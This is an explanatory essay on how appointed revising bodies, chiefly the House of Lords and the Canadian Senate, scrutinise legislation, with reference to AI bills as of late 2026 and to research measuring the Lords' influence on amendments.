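# Appointed expert review bodies and the slow scrutiny of AI legislation

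## What is an insulated expert revising body, and what would it review?

An insulated expert revising body is a group of people with some relevant knowledge who examine proposed laws and keep their seats without having to win elections. The best-known kind is the appointed upper house of parliament, especially the British House of Lords and the Canadian Senate. Law commissions and standing scientific committees do related work outside parliament. Law commissions are permanent public bodies that review areas of law and recommend reforms, often with a draft bill. Standing scientific committees are permanent panels of appointed specialists that advise lawmakers or regulators. "Review body" here means any appointed body that examines proposed law, whether or not it sits in parliament. A "revising chamber" is a second house of parliament whose main work is to examine and amend bills, while the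 first house has the final say.

An insulated expert revising body is appealing for AI legislation because the subject is technical and elected politicians are short of time. The drawback is that voters cannot remove the reviewers. How much either point matters depends on the body, because these bodies differ more than their shared label suggests.

### Four features that vary separately

Review bodies differ in how members get their seats, what protects them from electoral pressure, what they know, and what they can do to a bill. Protection from electoral pressure is called insulation, and it can come from appointment, long terms or a ban on reappointment. Powers over a bill range from advising on it, through delaying and amending it, to blocking it.

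| Body | How members get seats | Protection from voters | Knowledge | Power over a bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House of Lords | Prime minister nominates most; a commission proposes some non-party members; 26 bishops sit by virtue of office | Membership for life, except for bishops | Mixed: former ministers, party figures, specialists | Amend; delay most bills by about a year |
| Canadian Senate | Governor general appoints on the prime minister's advice | A seat until age 75 | Mixed, much like the Lords | Amend or block |
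| Law commission | Ministers appoint | Fixed terms, often renewable | Law | Advise, often with a draft bill |
| Standing scientific committee | Ministers or an agency appoint | Fixed terms, often renewable | A scientific field | Advise |

None of the four bodies combines a specialist membership with a power to block legislation. The Lords and the Senate, the more powerful two, do not require members to have specialist knowledge, although many have it. Ministers choose law commissioners and committee scientists for their expertise, but these experts can only advise.

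Appointment, insulation and expertise are also separate properties. The hereditary peers, who sat in the Lords until April 2026, are a good example. They held inherited titles and sat under an exception in a 1999 Act, with by-elections to fill vacancies. The House of Lords Library counts 85 of them on 10 March 2026. They were highly insulated even though nobody had appointed them, and Lord Trefgarne had sat for 63 years and 8 months. A title is not evidence of expertise, though decades in a chamber do teach people something. The opposition argued that it relied on hereditary members' experience on its front bench and in committees, and the government accepted this.

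The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended hereditary peers' right to sit when the parliamentary session closed on 29 April. But according to the House of Lords Library, 29 of the 85 received life peerages and returned as appointed members, with the same knowledge and insulation as before. The chamber now consists only of life peers and bishops, according to *Peerages and Membership of the House of Lords* (2026), a post on the legal blog obiterj that cites a House of Commons Library briefing.

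*Lords of reason*, an opinion piece by Stevens in favour of the House of Lords, contrasts it with Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states' governments and has strong vetoes over many laws. Those governments appoint their own ministers to the Bundesrat and can recall them, so its members, though appointed, still depend on the next state election.

Protecting members from voters does not protect them from parties, either. In *The Effect of Trudeau's New Senate Selection Process in Perspective*, Heard (2019) found that only 11 of the 928 senators appointed by Canadian governments between 1867 and 2013 entered as independents. After the 2015 election, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had an advisory board draw up a list of five candidates from which the prime minister chose. In the Lords, Stevens explains, an appointments commission recommends non-party members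 on merit and vets every nominee for propriety. That vetting checks character and conflicts of interest, but not whether a party's nominee knows anything about the laws the chamber examines.

"Expert" is also ambiguous because it can refer to knowledge of lawmaking and policy or to knowledge of a particular field. A retired judge with twenty years on Lords committees may spot a badly drafted power at once but have no idea how developers test an AI model, while a machine-learning researcher would have the opposite problem. Heard reports that the Canadian Senate is usually defended on the grounds that its members have both kinds of knowledge, since they had notable careers before appointment and become familiar with public policy by staying longer than MPs do. The two kinds may matter at different points for AI bills, and a body with only one of them has limited expertise.

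### How a British bill becomes law

The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) is a recent example of the legislative route. It would strengthen the protection of essential services such as health, energy and drinking water against cyber attack. Its dates come from the bill's official UK Parliament page.

The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 at first reading, a formality without debate. MPs debated its principle at second reading on 6 January 2026. In February, a committee of MPs went through the text and took 40 written submissions, including papers from Microsoft, Cloudflare, Liberty and Privacy International, and the campaign group PauseAI UK. On 16 June the bill had its report stage, where any MP may propose changes and the Speaker selects which ones the house debates. Third reading, the final vote on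 the whole bill, followed the same day.

The bill went to the Lords on 17 June and began the same stages again. Peers held their second reading on 14 July. Two permanent Lords committees also reported on it that month: the Constitution Committee, and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks the powers a bill gives ministers to make detailed rules later. On 1 and 3 September peers discussed amendments in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber and debates without voting. The contested votes come at report stage. Procedure in the Lords is looser than in the Commons because no Speaker selects amendments and the government cannot impose a timetable to cut debate short. A peer who raises an awkward technical point can therefore nearly always get a minister to answer it.

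If the Lords changes a bill that began in the Commons, the changes go back to MPs. MPs can accept each one, reject it or offer an alternative, and the Lords then responds in the same way. This exchange, called ping-pong, covers only the points still in dispute and continues until the two houses agree on one text. Royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, turns the agreed text into an Act.

Ping-pong can end in double insistence, a deadlock in which each house insists on its position twice without offering an alternative, and the bill normally falls. This seldom happens because either house can avoid it by proposing new wording, even wording that changes little. The possibility still gives peers some leverage, because the government usually wants its bill more than the Lords wants any one amendment.

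Four rules limit that leverage, two of them in statute and two in custom.

The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 give the Lords a suspensory veto, which is a power to delay a bill for a fixed time but not to stop it for good. If the Lords rejects a Commons bill, or will not pass it in a form that MPs accept, the Commons can pass the same bill again in the next session. If the Lords rejects it again, the bill can go for royal assent without the Lords' consent. At least a year must separate the Commons' second reading in the first session from its final vote in the next, and the bill must reach the Lords at least a month before each session ends. Only seven Acts became law this way between 1911 and 2025, most recently the Hunting Act 2004. The procedure does not cover bills that start in the Lords or secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an existing Act. Peers can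 still reject secondary legislation outright, though Stevens notes that by convention they are cautious about doing so.

The same Acts set a stricter limit for money bills, which deal only with taxation and public spending. The Lords can delay them for no more than a month.

Under the Salisbury convention as it now stands, the House of Lords does not vote down a government bill that carries out a clear manifesto pledge, or wreck it by amendment. The convention dates from 1945, when a Labour government had a large majority in the Commons but very few peers, and the Conservative leader in the Lords agreed that his side would not defeat what the voters had just endorsed. Peers may still amend such a bill in ways that leave the pledge intact, though people can disagree about which amendments do. The convention does not protect a bill that responds to a development no manifesto foresaw, and a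 good deal of AI legislation could be of this kind.

Finally, the Commons has financial privilege, its claim to the final say on tax and spending. When a Lords amendment would cost public money, MPs can reject it and give privilege as their only reason. The Lords then does not insist on that amendment, though it may send back a different one. Privilege applies much more widely than the rule on money bills because it covers single amendments to an ordinary bill. MPs could easily use it to reject an amendment that set up a new AI regulator with its own budget.

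### Where Canada differs

The founders of the Canadian Parliament copied the British model, and a bill there goes through the same readings and a committee stage in each house. Senate committees can also begin early, with a "pre-study" of a bill that the Commons has not yet passed. Unlike Britain, Canada has no Parliament Acts for ordinary legislation, so the Senate can refuse a bill for good. Its formal powers are nearly equal to those of the Commons, with two main exceptions. Bills to tax or spend must start in the Commons, and the Senate can delay most constitutional amendments for 180 days but not block them. A government whose bill is stuck in the Senate may ask the monarch to approve four or eight extra senators, which has happened once, in 1990, over a new sales tax.

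Senators seldom use these powers to the full. They killed a government bill on abortion in 1991, on a tied vote, and people still cite the case because it was unusual. Heard found that 551 of the 588 government bills that came from the Commons between 1997 and 2019 became law. The other 37 died when a session or a parliament ended, and only three of those had passed the Senate with amendments that the houses had not resolved. Many of the rest died because they arrived late, as 19 of the bills had reached the Senate within 90 days of the end of a session. Senators are even more reluctant to use their powers on appropriation bills, which authorise government spending, because of a widespread view that an unelected house cannot properly amend them.

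Canada's Senate has much more formal power than the House of Lords. Yet in Heard's comparison, the Senate amended 11 government bills from the Commons between 2006 and 2015, while the Lords amended 70 in roughly the same years. These raw counts are only a rough guide, because the two parliaments handle different numbers of bills. Even so, a gap this large suggests that formal power is a poor predictor of how much a chamber revises. More power may even lead to less revision. Peers can press an amendment knowing that the Commons can eventually override them, whereas senators who refuse to give way may block an elected government's bill for good. Heard notes that Canada's Supreme Court described the Senate in 2014 as a complement to the Commons, not a rival.

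### AI legislation in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest statute, the AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and puts separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The European Commission has since proposed simplifying parts of the Act and postponing some of the duties, so a review body would have proposed amendments to examine as well as the original.

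The US Congress has passed no general AI statute, although members have proposed several. States have filled part of the gap. In 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York enacted a comparable law, the RAISE Act. Voters elect both houses of Congress, so an appointed American review body would have to sit outside the legislature.

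Canada's government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger bill. It died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, before it reached the Senate. MPs now have so many AI studies under way that a proposal for a permanent Commons committee on AI is attracting interest across parties, as Legree (2026) reported on 1 December in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*.

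Britain has no dedicated AI Act and has been making AI law through the cyber security bill. Pressure from parliamentarians grew in September, and Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said in a written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government was considering how the bill could cover AI cyber risks and loss of control, for instance through near-miss reporting. A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

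In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the same clause far more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith also complained that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving a single day as the only real chance to scrutinise it in either house. That is a slight overstatement, because the Commons must also agree to any clause added in the Lords. But MPs had finished their committee, report and third reading stages four months earlier, and ping-pong, the exchange of amendments between the houses, gives them only a short debate and no committee. What little detailed scrutiny the clause received therefore took place in the unelected Lords.

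The peers doing that work have limited technical help of their own. According to Narayan's statement, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical specialists. Much of the British state's knowledge of AI is therefore held by the government, which writes the bills.

A dedicated British AI bill remains some way off. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for comprehensive legislation with duties proportionate to risk. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree on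 the core principle that humans always keep control of AI systems. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter reported on 2 December that the government had set no timetable for a bill.

If a bill comes before the next election, peers will probably have to treat it as a manifesto bill, because Labour promised in 2024, under a different leader, to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Salisbury convention would then stop the Lords from voting the bill down, so peers could influence it only through amendments.

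## Why might such a body improve a law, and how could one tell?

If peers can shape a British AI bill only through amendments, what matters is whether amendments from such a body make laws better. The argument that they do rests on four premises:

1. Elected assemblies make certain kinds of mistake again and again.
2. They do so partly because of how their members win and keep seats.
3. A body whose members get their seats in another way will make different mistakes.
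4. The mistakes it corrects matter more than the delay it causes and the errors it adds.

The claims about elected assemblies are the oldest. The case for an expert review body depends mostly on the claim that another body will make different mistakes. The claim about costs and benefits is the hardest to check.

### The argument and its sources

In *The Federalist 62*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed US Senate, James Madison listed the faults of a single large lawmaking assembly. Such an assembly, he argued, gives way to sudden passions and follows factious leaders into bad decisions. Its members leave private occupations for a short time in office and have no lasting reason to study the law, so they make mistakes out of ignorance more than malice. Each election in the American states also replaced about half the representatives, and policy changed with them. Madison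 saw evidence of these faults in the many laws that repealed, explained or amended earlier ones, which he called "monuments of deficient wisdom". He also thought constant change favoured rich and well-informed people, who could follow the new rules and profit from them.

Madison's remedy was a smaller body with long terms, as unlike the lower house as republican principles allowed. He admitted that an extra check on legislation could do harm, but accepted the risk because American governments seemed to suffer mainly from making too much law too easily. That was a judgement about the 1780s, and someone who worries that a country will pass its AI law too late could accept the rest of his argument and still oppose the check.

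John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attributed the problem more to a lack of skill than to temperament. Every clause of a law has to fit the other clauses and the rest of the statute book, and Mill thought no large assembly voting clause by clause could manage that. He wrote that bills came out of committee missing provisions that the rest depended on. Members had inserted other clauses to please some private interest, or because they knew only a little about the subject and did not foresee the consequences.

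Mill's solution was a Commission of Legislation, no larger than a cabinet, whose members the Crown would appoint for five years at a time. The commission would draft the laws, supplying the "intelligence" in lawmaking while Parliament supplied the "will". Parliament could order the commission to prepare a bill and could then pass the bill, reject it or send it back, but not alter it.

In Mill's design, expert commissioners draft a law and elected members then decide on it, whereas peers in a revising chamber usually amend what an elected house has already passed. Mill did think the Lords less busy and less given to meddling than the Commons, and he suggested making the commissioners life peers. But the argument that drafting laws takes skill supports a small specialist body, because a chamber of several hundred generalists voting on clauses has much the same weakness that Mill criticized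 in the Commons.

In 1992 the political scientist William Riker offered another reason for a second chamber, which is that it can act as a brake. *Bicameralism*, Testa's survey of the formal models, explains the problem Riker and others had in mind, that majority voting can go round in circles. Suppose three equal groups of legislators must choose between licensing AI developers, requiring them to test their models, and making them liable for harm. The first group ranks the options in that order. The second ranks testing first, then liability, then licensing. The third ranks liability first, then licensing, then testing. Two groups prefer licensing to testing, two prefer testing to liability, and two prefer liability to licensing, so there is always a majority for replacing whatever law is in force. If the first group controls a second chamber with a veto, it can block any replacement for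 licensing once licensing is law.

This kind of brake makes law more stable, but not necessarily better. Testa describes a model by Muthoo and Shepsle in which the existing law may be the only one that two chambers can both accept, even though a single chamber would have changed it. The argument also depends on the second chamber having a veto. The Canadian Senate has one but seldom uses it, and the Lords can only delay most bills. Where both chambers can start bills, as in the United States, the two together may enact more law than one would, according to *How Separation-of-Power Systems Can Disrupt, Rather than Preserve, the Status Quo* on the website Law & Liberty.

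The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought a second chamber must be either mischievous or superfluous. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, disagrees. According to *Waldron on Bicameralism* (2012), a summary on the legal blog Double Aspect, he thinks no single way of filling an assembly can represent millions of people perfectly, so a chamber that represents them on another basis adds something. In *Bicameralism* (2012), Waldron infers that the justification for a second chamber depends on how it differs from the first, and that the most important difference may be its relation to the executive. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought Virginia's proposed senate was too like the lower house because the same electors would choose both, according to Law & Liberty.

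Waldron does not conclude that a second chamber should be appointed, however. Double Aspect quotes him calling Canada's appointment system "creaky and decrepit", and describes a preference for elected members with long terms, whom voters would choose as good overseers of legislation. On this view, a second chamber is worth having because it is independent of the government, and appointment is at most one way to achieve that.

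### Five mechanisms

A review body could improve a law by giving it a second look, bringing different information, taking a longer view, being less bound by party discipline, or leading ministers to change a bill before they introduce it. Each of these can work without the others, and each can fail in its own way.

A second look may help even if the second group is no wiser than the first. People who come fresh to a text notice things that earlier readers missed, and a pause lets anger about a scandal cool. But *Dreaming Double* (Double Aspect, 2012) objects that if the first house has debated a bill fully, a second full debate may add little. Each house may also read less carefully because it expects the other to catch mistakes. *Too Many Steps of Review?* (Law & Liberty) describes a university department head who noticed documents passing through a series of reviewers with glaring errors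 intact, apparently because everyone assumed that someone else would check. Reviewers also need the means to do the work. Brown and Garlick (2023) found that in US state legislatures with less capacity for policy work, the two chambers divide up the agenda and largely endorse each other's bills.

A stronger reason for having two bodies is that they may have different information. *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* (Vermeule, 2011) points out that a second opinion can help even when less accurate than the first, provided the two advisers make different errors. Testa describes a model by Rogers in which two chambers assess a situation independently, exchange what they have learned and pass better policy than one chamber would.

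The independence condition is hard to meet. Vermeule gives the example of doctors who all learned the same false belief in training, so that a patient gains little by consulting twelve of them instead of two. Peers and MPs would have the same problem if they all relied on the same developer's briefing to understand an AI model.

Reviewers may also copy the first opinion. A senator who sees that the other house passed a bill by a large majority may set private doubts aside, and the second vote then adds no new information. Iaryczower and colleagues, whose model Testa also describes, treat the size of the first majority as useful evidence of a bill's quality. That makes sense if members of the first house voted on what they knew, but much less if they voted as their party told them to.

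In *The Federalist 63*, Madison argues for a body that lasts long enough to be answerable for measures that work slowly. Voters can judge measures that take effect at once, but others depend on a chain of connected steps, and an assembly elected for a year can supply only one or two of them. Madison compares holding such an assembly answerable for the result to blaming a tenant with a one-year lease for not finishing improvements that take six years.

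This supports the Lords and the Canadian Senate less than it seems to. Madison's senators had six-year terms, after which the state legislatures could replace them. A life peer has time to see a policy through but never has to answer for it at an election or a reappointment. Secure tenure lets members take a long view but gives them no reason to, and a member who stays for decades may be slow to notice that a technology has changed. Mill wanted commissioners' terms to lapse after five years, partly to make it easy to drop bad ones.

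Party discipline should be weaker where ministers have less to offer legislators. Waldron proposed drawing all cabinet ministers from the lower house, since members of the second chamber who cannot join the cabinet are harder to tempt or bully. Double Aspect doubts that this would be enough, because Canadian senators with no prospect of a cabinet post could still be quite partisan, as are many US senators with no ambition to join the executive. Independence can also attract outside pressure. McCallion (2022), in *From Private Influence to Public Amendment?*, cites Bridgman's finding that lobbyists disproportionately target Canada's independent senators, who have no prior commitment to a party's position.

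Ministers may also change a bill early because they expect opposition. Meg Russell of University College London and Daniel Gover of Queen Mary University of London called this the power of anticipated reactions in their evidence to the Lords Constitution Committee for *The legislative process* (2018). Before a British bill reaches Parliament, civil servants write a "handling strategy" that predicts who will oppose which parts and what the government could concede. A cabinet committee approves the strategy along with the bill. The government's drafting guide tells departments to anticipate the views of the Lords committee on delegated powers so that they need not amend the bill later. Gover gave the example of a 10% cut in housing benefit for long-term unemployed people, which ministers announced in a Budget and then left out of the Welfare Reform Bill.

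Russell thought this was probably the most important kind of influence and also the hardest to measure. A parliament that ministers carefully avoid provoking could look, from outside, just like one with no power. That makes the claim hard to refute, and a defender of any weak chamber can use it. It is also hard to tell whose reaction ministers feared. Russell said they worry most about their own backbenchers in the Commons, so the Lords may deserve only part of the credit.

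Lord Judge, a member of the committee, asked why bills still contained so many delegated powers if departments were so wary of criticism. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, replied that departments mostly anticipate objections to the procedure attached to a power, and think less about how many powers they take. Anticipating criticism may therefore improve a bill's details without changing its general approach.

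### A bill with 20 flaws

Much depends on whether the two houses judge independently. If, for example, a bill has 20 flaws and the first house corrects half of them, the final Act will contain the other 10, minus any the second house corrects, plus any it adds.

Suppose the second house can find 8 of the original 20 flaws, or 40%. If its judgement is independent of the first house's, the first house will already have corrected about 4 of those 8. The second house then catches the other 4, which is 40% of the remaining 10, and leaves 6. Now suppose it is equally skilful but tends to miss the same flaws as the first house, so that 7 of its 8 finds have already been corrected. It then catches only 1 of the remaining 10, or 10%, and leaves 9. A single mistaken amendment brings the total back to 10, and the second house has delayed the law without reducing the number of flaws.

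Adding stages does not make up for this. If each further stage also finds 10% of the remaining flaws, it takes five of them to get below 6 flaws, and one independent house came close to that alone. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the flaws that several similar reviewers miss are the ones they are worst at seeing.

The first house may also become careless if it relies on the second. Suppose a bill has 20 flaws, and MPs who count on the Lords to correct them find only 8 instead of 10. If the Lords then catch 10% of the remaining 12, about 11 flaws are left, which is worse than the 10 that one careful house would leave. An independent second house would still leave only about 7, so it can make up for a good deal of carelessness in the first.

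Independence of judgement therefore matters more than the number of stages, and it can matter more than competence. Vermeule cites an example by Ladha in which two newcomers, each right only 30% of the time, join three people who are each right 80% of the time. On average, three of the five are right. If their errors are spread so that exactly three are right on every occasion, the majority is always right. Real errors will not be spread so evenly, and Vermeule warns that the loss of competence may outweigh the gain in variety. Still, the example gives a reason to include people from outside a field in a body that reviews laws about it.

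Real flaws also differ in importance. A house that finds one flaw may do more good than one that finds four, if that flaw is a definition of "AI system" that leaves out the most dangerous models.

### What would count as a better law?

An essay on Lords reform published by Middle Temple, a society of English barristers, distinguishes two kinds of quality in a law. Formal quality is whether the law, as drafted, will do what its drafters intended. Substantive quality is whether the problem needs a law at all and whether this one goes too far or not far enough. A rule that AI developers must report "serious incidents" has poor formal quality if nobody can tell what counts as one. If the definition is clear but reporting does nothing to prevent harm, the rule has poor substantive quality.

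Formal improvements are not always easy to separate from policy changes. The essay gives Lord Anderson's successful amendment to the Judicial Review and Courts Bill as an example of formal improvement. The amendment removed a presumption that when a court struck down an unlawful government decision, the ruling would apply only to the future. This may have made the law more workable, but whether people should get a remedy for past unlawful treatment is also a question of policy.

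Vermeule's theory assumes that the people giving opinions share the same goals and differ only in what they know. This is plausible for a contradictory clause, which hardly anyone wants. It is much less plausible for a dispute over how much innovation to give up for safety, where the second house may simply have different preferences from the first. Replacing elected members' preferences with those of appointed members does not correct a mistake, and it raises the democratic objection directly.

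### How researchers measure scrutiny

The simplest measure is the amendment rate, which McCallion defines as the percentage of government bills that the Canadian Senate passed at third reading with amendments. A bill with one small correction counts the same as a bill that senators largely rewrote. Counting individual amendments causes a different problem, because deleting one clause can mean changing both the English and French texts and every other clause that refers to it. McCallion therefore also counted motions to amend, treating each as one attempt to change policy. Researchers can instead measure the share of the text that changed.

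Even a careful count of amendments leaves out private influence. Senators told McCallion that they used to influence bills in closed meetings of the governing party's caucus, a claim outsiders cannot confirm. Once they lost access to those meetings, they came to see amendments as their main tool. Some of the later rise in the Canadian amendment rate may therefore reflect influence that senators used to exercise in private.

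Another method is to count government defeats in the second chamber that the first house does not overturn. In these cases, ministers clearly had to accept a change they did not want. But the count covers only open conflict. Russell told the committee that defeats in the Lords were common in the early years of Tony Blair's government and then declined somewhat, because ministers got better at predicting and preventing them. The number of defeats can therefore fall while the chamber's influence grows. A defeat may also stand because the session is nearly over and ministers need the bill, whatever the merits of the change.

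Most changes that respond to pressure from Parliament are made through government amendments, so someone who simply counts amendments would credit those changes to ministers. Russell and Gover instead traced who had first raised the point behind each government amendment. For 12 bills from 2005 to 2012, they logged every amendment, read all the debates and conducted about 120 interviews. They found that most of the substantive government amendments responded to parliamentary pressure.

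Tracing where changes to a bill came from reveals much that votes don't show, but it is slow, so it can be done for only a few bills. It is also better at finding the source of an idea than at explaining why the government accepted it. A peer may table a change that a charity suggested, and ministers may accept it only because their own MPs are restless. Some changes may be concessions the government was ready to make from the start.

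Unlike these measures, expert coding tries to assess quality. Specialists read a bill as it entered a chamber and as it left, ideally without knowing which version came later, and score the differences against agreed criteria. Several coders work separately so that researchers can see how far they agree. Specialists can usually tell whether a definition works or two clauses conflict, but their scores on whether a duty on AI developers is too strict will partly reflect their own politics. Lawyers who code amendments written by other lawyers may also miss what the drafters missed.

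Researchers can also judge a law by what happened after it passed, which avoids relying on anyone's prediction. They can check whether the legislature soon repealed or amended it, as Madison did informally, or how often people fought over its meaning in court. These signs are ambiguous for technology law. A legislature may amend an AI Act because it was badly drafted or because AI changed. Litigation depends on how much money is at stake and who can afford lawyers, and a law that nobody enforces may cause none. The information is also patchy. Fox told the committee in 2018 that Britain had no systematic process for checking how Acts worked in practice some years after they passed.

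More amendments do not necessarily make a better law. A careless bill can be amended a hundred times and still be worse than a careful bill that passes unamended. Some amendments correct the government's own drafting errors, some satisfy a lobby, and some are mistakes of the kind Mill described. McCallion counted amendments to learn how willing senators were to challenge the government, but senators who are very willing to challenge it can still be wrong.

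Every method also lacks a counterfactual, because nobody can see the Act that would have passed without the review body. Removing the Lords amendments from the final text does not recover it. Without a second chamber, departments would draft without worrying about it, MPs might read bills more carefully because nobody would tidy up after them, and lobbyists would take their amendments elsewhere. Comparing countries with and without second chambers mixes up the chamber's effect with every other difference between them. Comparing one chamber before and after a change in its membership, with its powers unchanged, is more informative. Canada after 2015 comes close to this, but a new government took office that year and sent senators different bills.

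## What difference does the House of Lords make to bills?

In 1999, sixteen years before Canada changed the membership of its upper house, Britain passed an Act that removed 667 hereditary peers from the House of Lords without changing the chamber's powers. No party has had a majority there since, and governments often lose votes. How much these defeats matter depends on how many of them the Commons accepts.

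Russell and Sciara's *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (2008) examines every government defeat on legislation between 1999 and 2006. It finds 274, counting each dispute once however long the two houses argued over it. Russell's *A Stronger Second Chamber?* (2010) reports that the government wholly or substantially accepted the Lords' position in 110 of these cases (40%), made very minor concessions in another 17%, and rejected 42% outright. Peers won more often on major policies than on minor ones. Russell's *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament* (2015) extends the count to 406 defeats up to 2012 and scores 44% of them as a "win" or a "draw" for the Lords.

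The 40% includes cases where much of the pressure on the government came from MPs. For example, when Tony Blair's government tried to overturn a Lords amendment on a proposed offence of religious hatred, it lost the vote in the Commons as well. Russell and Gover (2017), summarising their book *Legislation at Westminster*, conclude that the Lords cannot force a change of policy alone, but that ministers often back down when government backbenchers share peers' concerns.

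### A bolder chamber after 1999

Many people expected the House of Lords Act 1999, which removed most hereditary peers, to make the Lords more compliant. Of the 640 hereditary peers registered to attend, 301 took the Conservative whip and only 19 the Labour whip, so a Labour government seemed to be removing its opponents. Russell tested the prediction of a more compliant Lords with a database of more than 1,200 votes, two surveys of peers and 70 interviews.

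The Lords' effect on bills depends on whether peers insist on their amendments as well as on how often they defeat the government. Peers defeated the Labour government of 1974–79 about 75 times a year, compared with 63 times a year in the 2001–05 parliament. But the old House seldom persisted. In the three years from October 1974, MPs rejected more than 400 Lords amendments, and peers gave up nearly all of them. Over the whole of that parliament, peers insisted on amendments to only 4 bills, compared with 17 in 2001–05.

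Some of the change may have had other causes. The Lords had long given Labour governments more trouble than Conservative ones, and peers had already held out for four rounds on an elections bill just before the hereditary members left. Russell acknowledged that a firm conclusion would have to wait for a Conservative government. UK Parliament's *Government defeats in the House of Lords* (2024) now allows that comparison. Conservative governments lost 578 votes in the Lords between 2015 and 2024, or about 64 a year, compared with between 11 and 15 a year under Margaret Thatcher and John Major. The coalition of 2010–15 lost about 20 a year, but it included the Liberal Democrats, who had usually decided whether Labour governments lost votes in the Lords.

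Ministers' habits changed too. Cabinet ministers from the 1970s told Russell that they had given the Lords little or no thought, and one remembered it as "a nuisance". Between February 2003 and May 2008, ministers advertised 89 open meetings with peers about bills that the House had not yet debated. But the written strategies for handling the Lords date from 1997, so the 1999 Act cannot have started them.

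These findings complicate the case for insulating members from voters, because members were about as insulated before 1999 as after. Russell attributes their greater boldness mainly to the new party balance, which meant every government needed votes from outside its own party, and to peers' belief that they now had a better right to intervene. In the 2007 survey, 86% of peers thought they had become more confident about demanding policy changes.

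### Who starts the changes that succeed?

Most amendments in the Lords pass without a government defeat. McFall (2022) reported in *Speech by the Lord Speaker* that peers made 1,029 amendments to government bills in the 2019–21 session, only 83 of which resulted from defeats.

*Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, by Russell, Gover and colleagues, has the best evidence on what happens to amendments. It logged 4,361 amendments to 12 bills and traced the government's amendments back to their sources. Ministers proposed 886 amendments, of which 839 passed. Everyone else proposed 3,475, of which 125 passed, all but 4 of them in the Lords. Parliament later reversed 99 of those 125, leaving 26 clear successes, less than 1% of the 3,475.

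Things look different if one follows the idea behind an amendment and not just its text. Typically a peer or MP proposes a change, a minister promises to think about it, the proposer withdraws it, and a government amendment with a similar effect appears later. Ministers prefer their own version partly to get the drafting right and partly to deny the opposition a visible victory. The researchers therefore linked amendments with similar effects into 2,050 "strands", and judged that 476 of these had contributed to a change in policy. Adding together their figures for the Labour and coalition years gives this breakdown:

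| Who began the strand | Strands | Contributed to a change | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government ministers | 186 | 182 | 98% |
| Opposition front benches | 1,188 | 147 | 12% |
| Opposition backbenchers | 266 | 46 | 17% |
| Government backbenchers | 186 | 45 | 24% |
| Crossbenchers (peers in no party group) | 42 | 7 | 17% |
| Other mixed groups | 174 | 49 | 28% |
| Others | 8 | 0 | 0% |

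People outside the government began 294 of the 476 strands, or 62%. The share is about 55% without the 70 strands that ministers resolved with one concession, when they deleted a list of 150 threatened public bodies from the Public Bodies Bill. *Meg Russell and Daniel Gover, legislation at Westminster* (Jones, 2018), a review of Russell and Gover's book, reports similar results for strands that clearly succeeded. Non-government members began 55% of these, or 45% if technical changes are included.

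Opposition front benches proposed many amendments only to make a minister explain a clause, and others to embarrass the government or advertise a rival policy. Their low success rate therefore overstates how often they failed to achieve their aims.

Both houses changed bills, but more of the formal changes happened in the Lords. Peers agreed 564 of the 964 amendments that passed, including 331 at Lords report stage. The Lords also gave opposition parties leverage they lacked in the Commons. Of the 139 successful strands begun by a single opposition party, 105 involved the Lords. Only 20 took place entirely in the Commons without help from government backbenchers.

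In 2005–10, strands with cross-party support led to a change 20% of the time, compared with 7% for strands that only one party backed. Half of the non-government strands that ran through both houses had cross-party support, which makes it hard to credit the resulting changes to one house. The researchers chose the 12 bills for variety rather than at random, so the exact percentages may not hold for other bills.

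### Two thousand changes

The Lord Speaker, Lord Forsyth, who presides over the chamber, gave a much larger total in a July 2026 speech, which the Hansard Society published as *Rewiring politics* (2026). Members tabled more than 11,000 amendments in the Lords during the 2024–26 session, and the House agreed to more than 2,000. Ministers tabled as many as 90% of those that passed, and Forsyth said they often did so because they had accepted peers' arguments.

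Forsyth did not say how often, but the 12-bill study allows a rough estimate. Russell and colleagues found that 69% of government amendments had little policy substance, and that 60% of the rest followed pressure from parliamentarians outside the government. If ministers tabled 1,800 of the 2,000 amendments, then about 1,240 were technical, clarifying or consequential, and about 560 changed policy, roughly 335 of them after parliamentary pressure. Russell also gives a lower count for the same 12 bills, in which 117 of the 886 government amendments were both substantive and responsive to Parliament. At that rate, about 240 of the 1,800 would be.

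The remaining 200 or so amendments came from outside the government. If later stages reversed four in five of them, as in the 12-bill sample, about 40 survived. On that estimate, a total of roughly 280 to 375 amendments, or around one in six of the 2,000, reflect policy changes won by parliamentarians.

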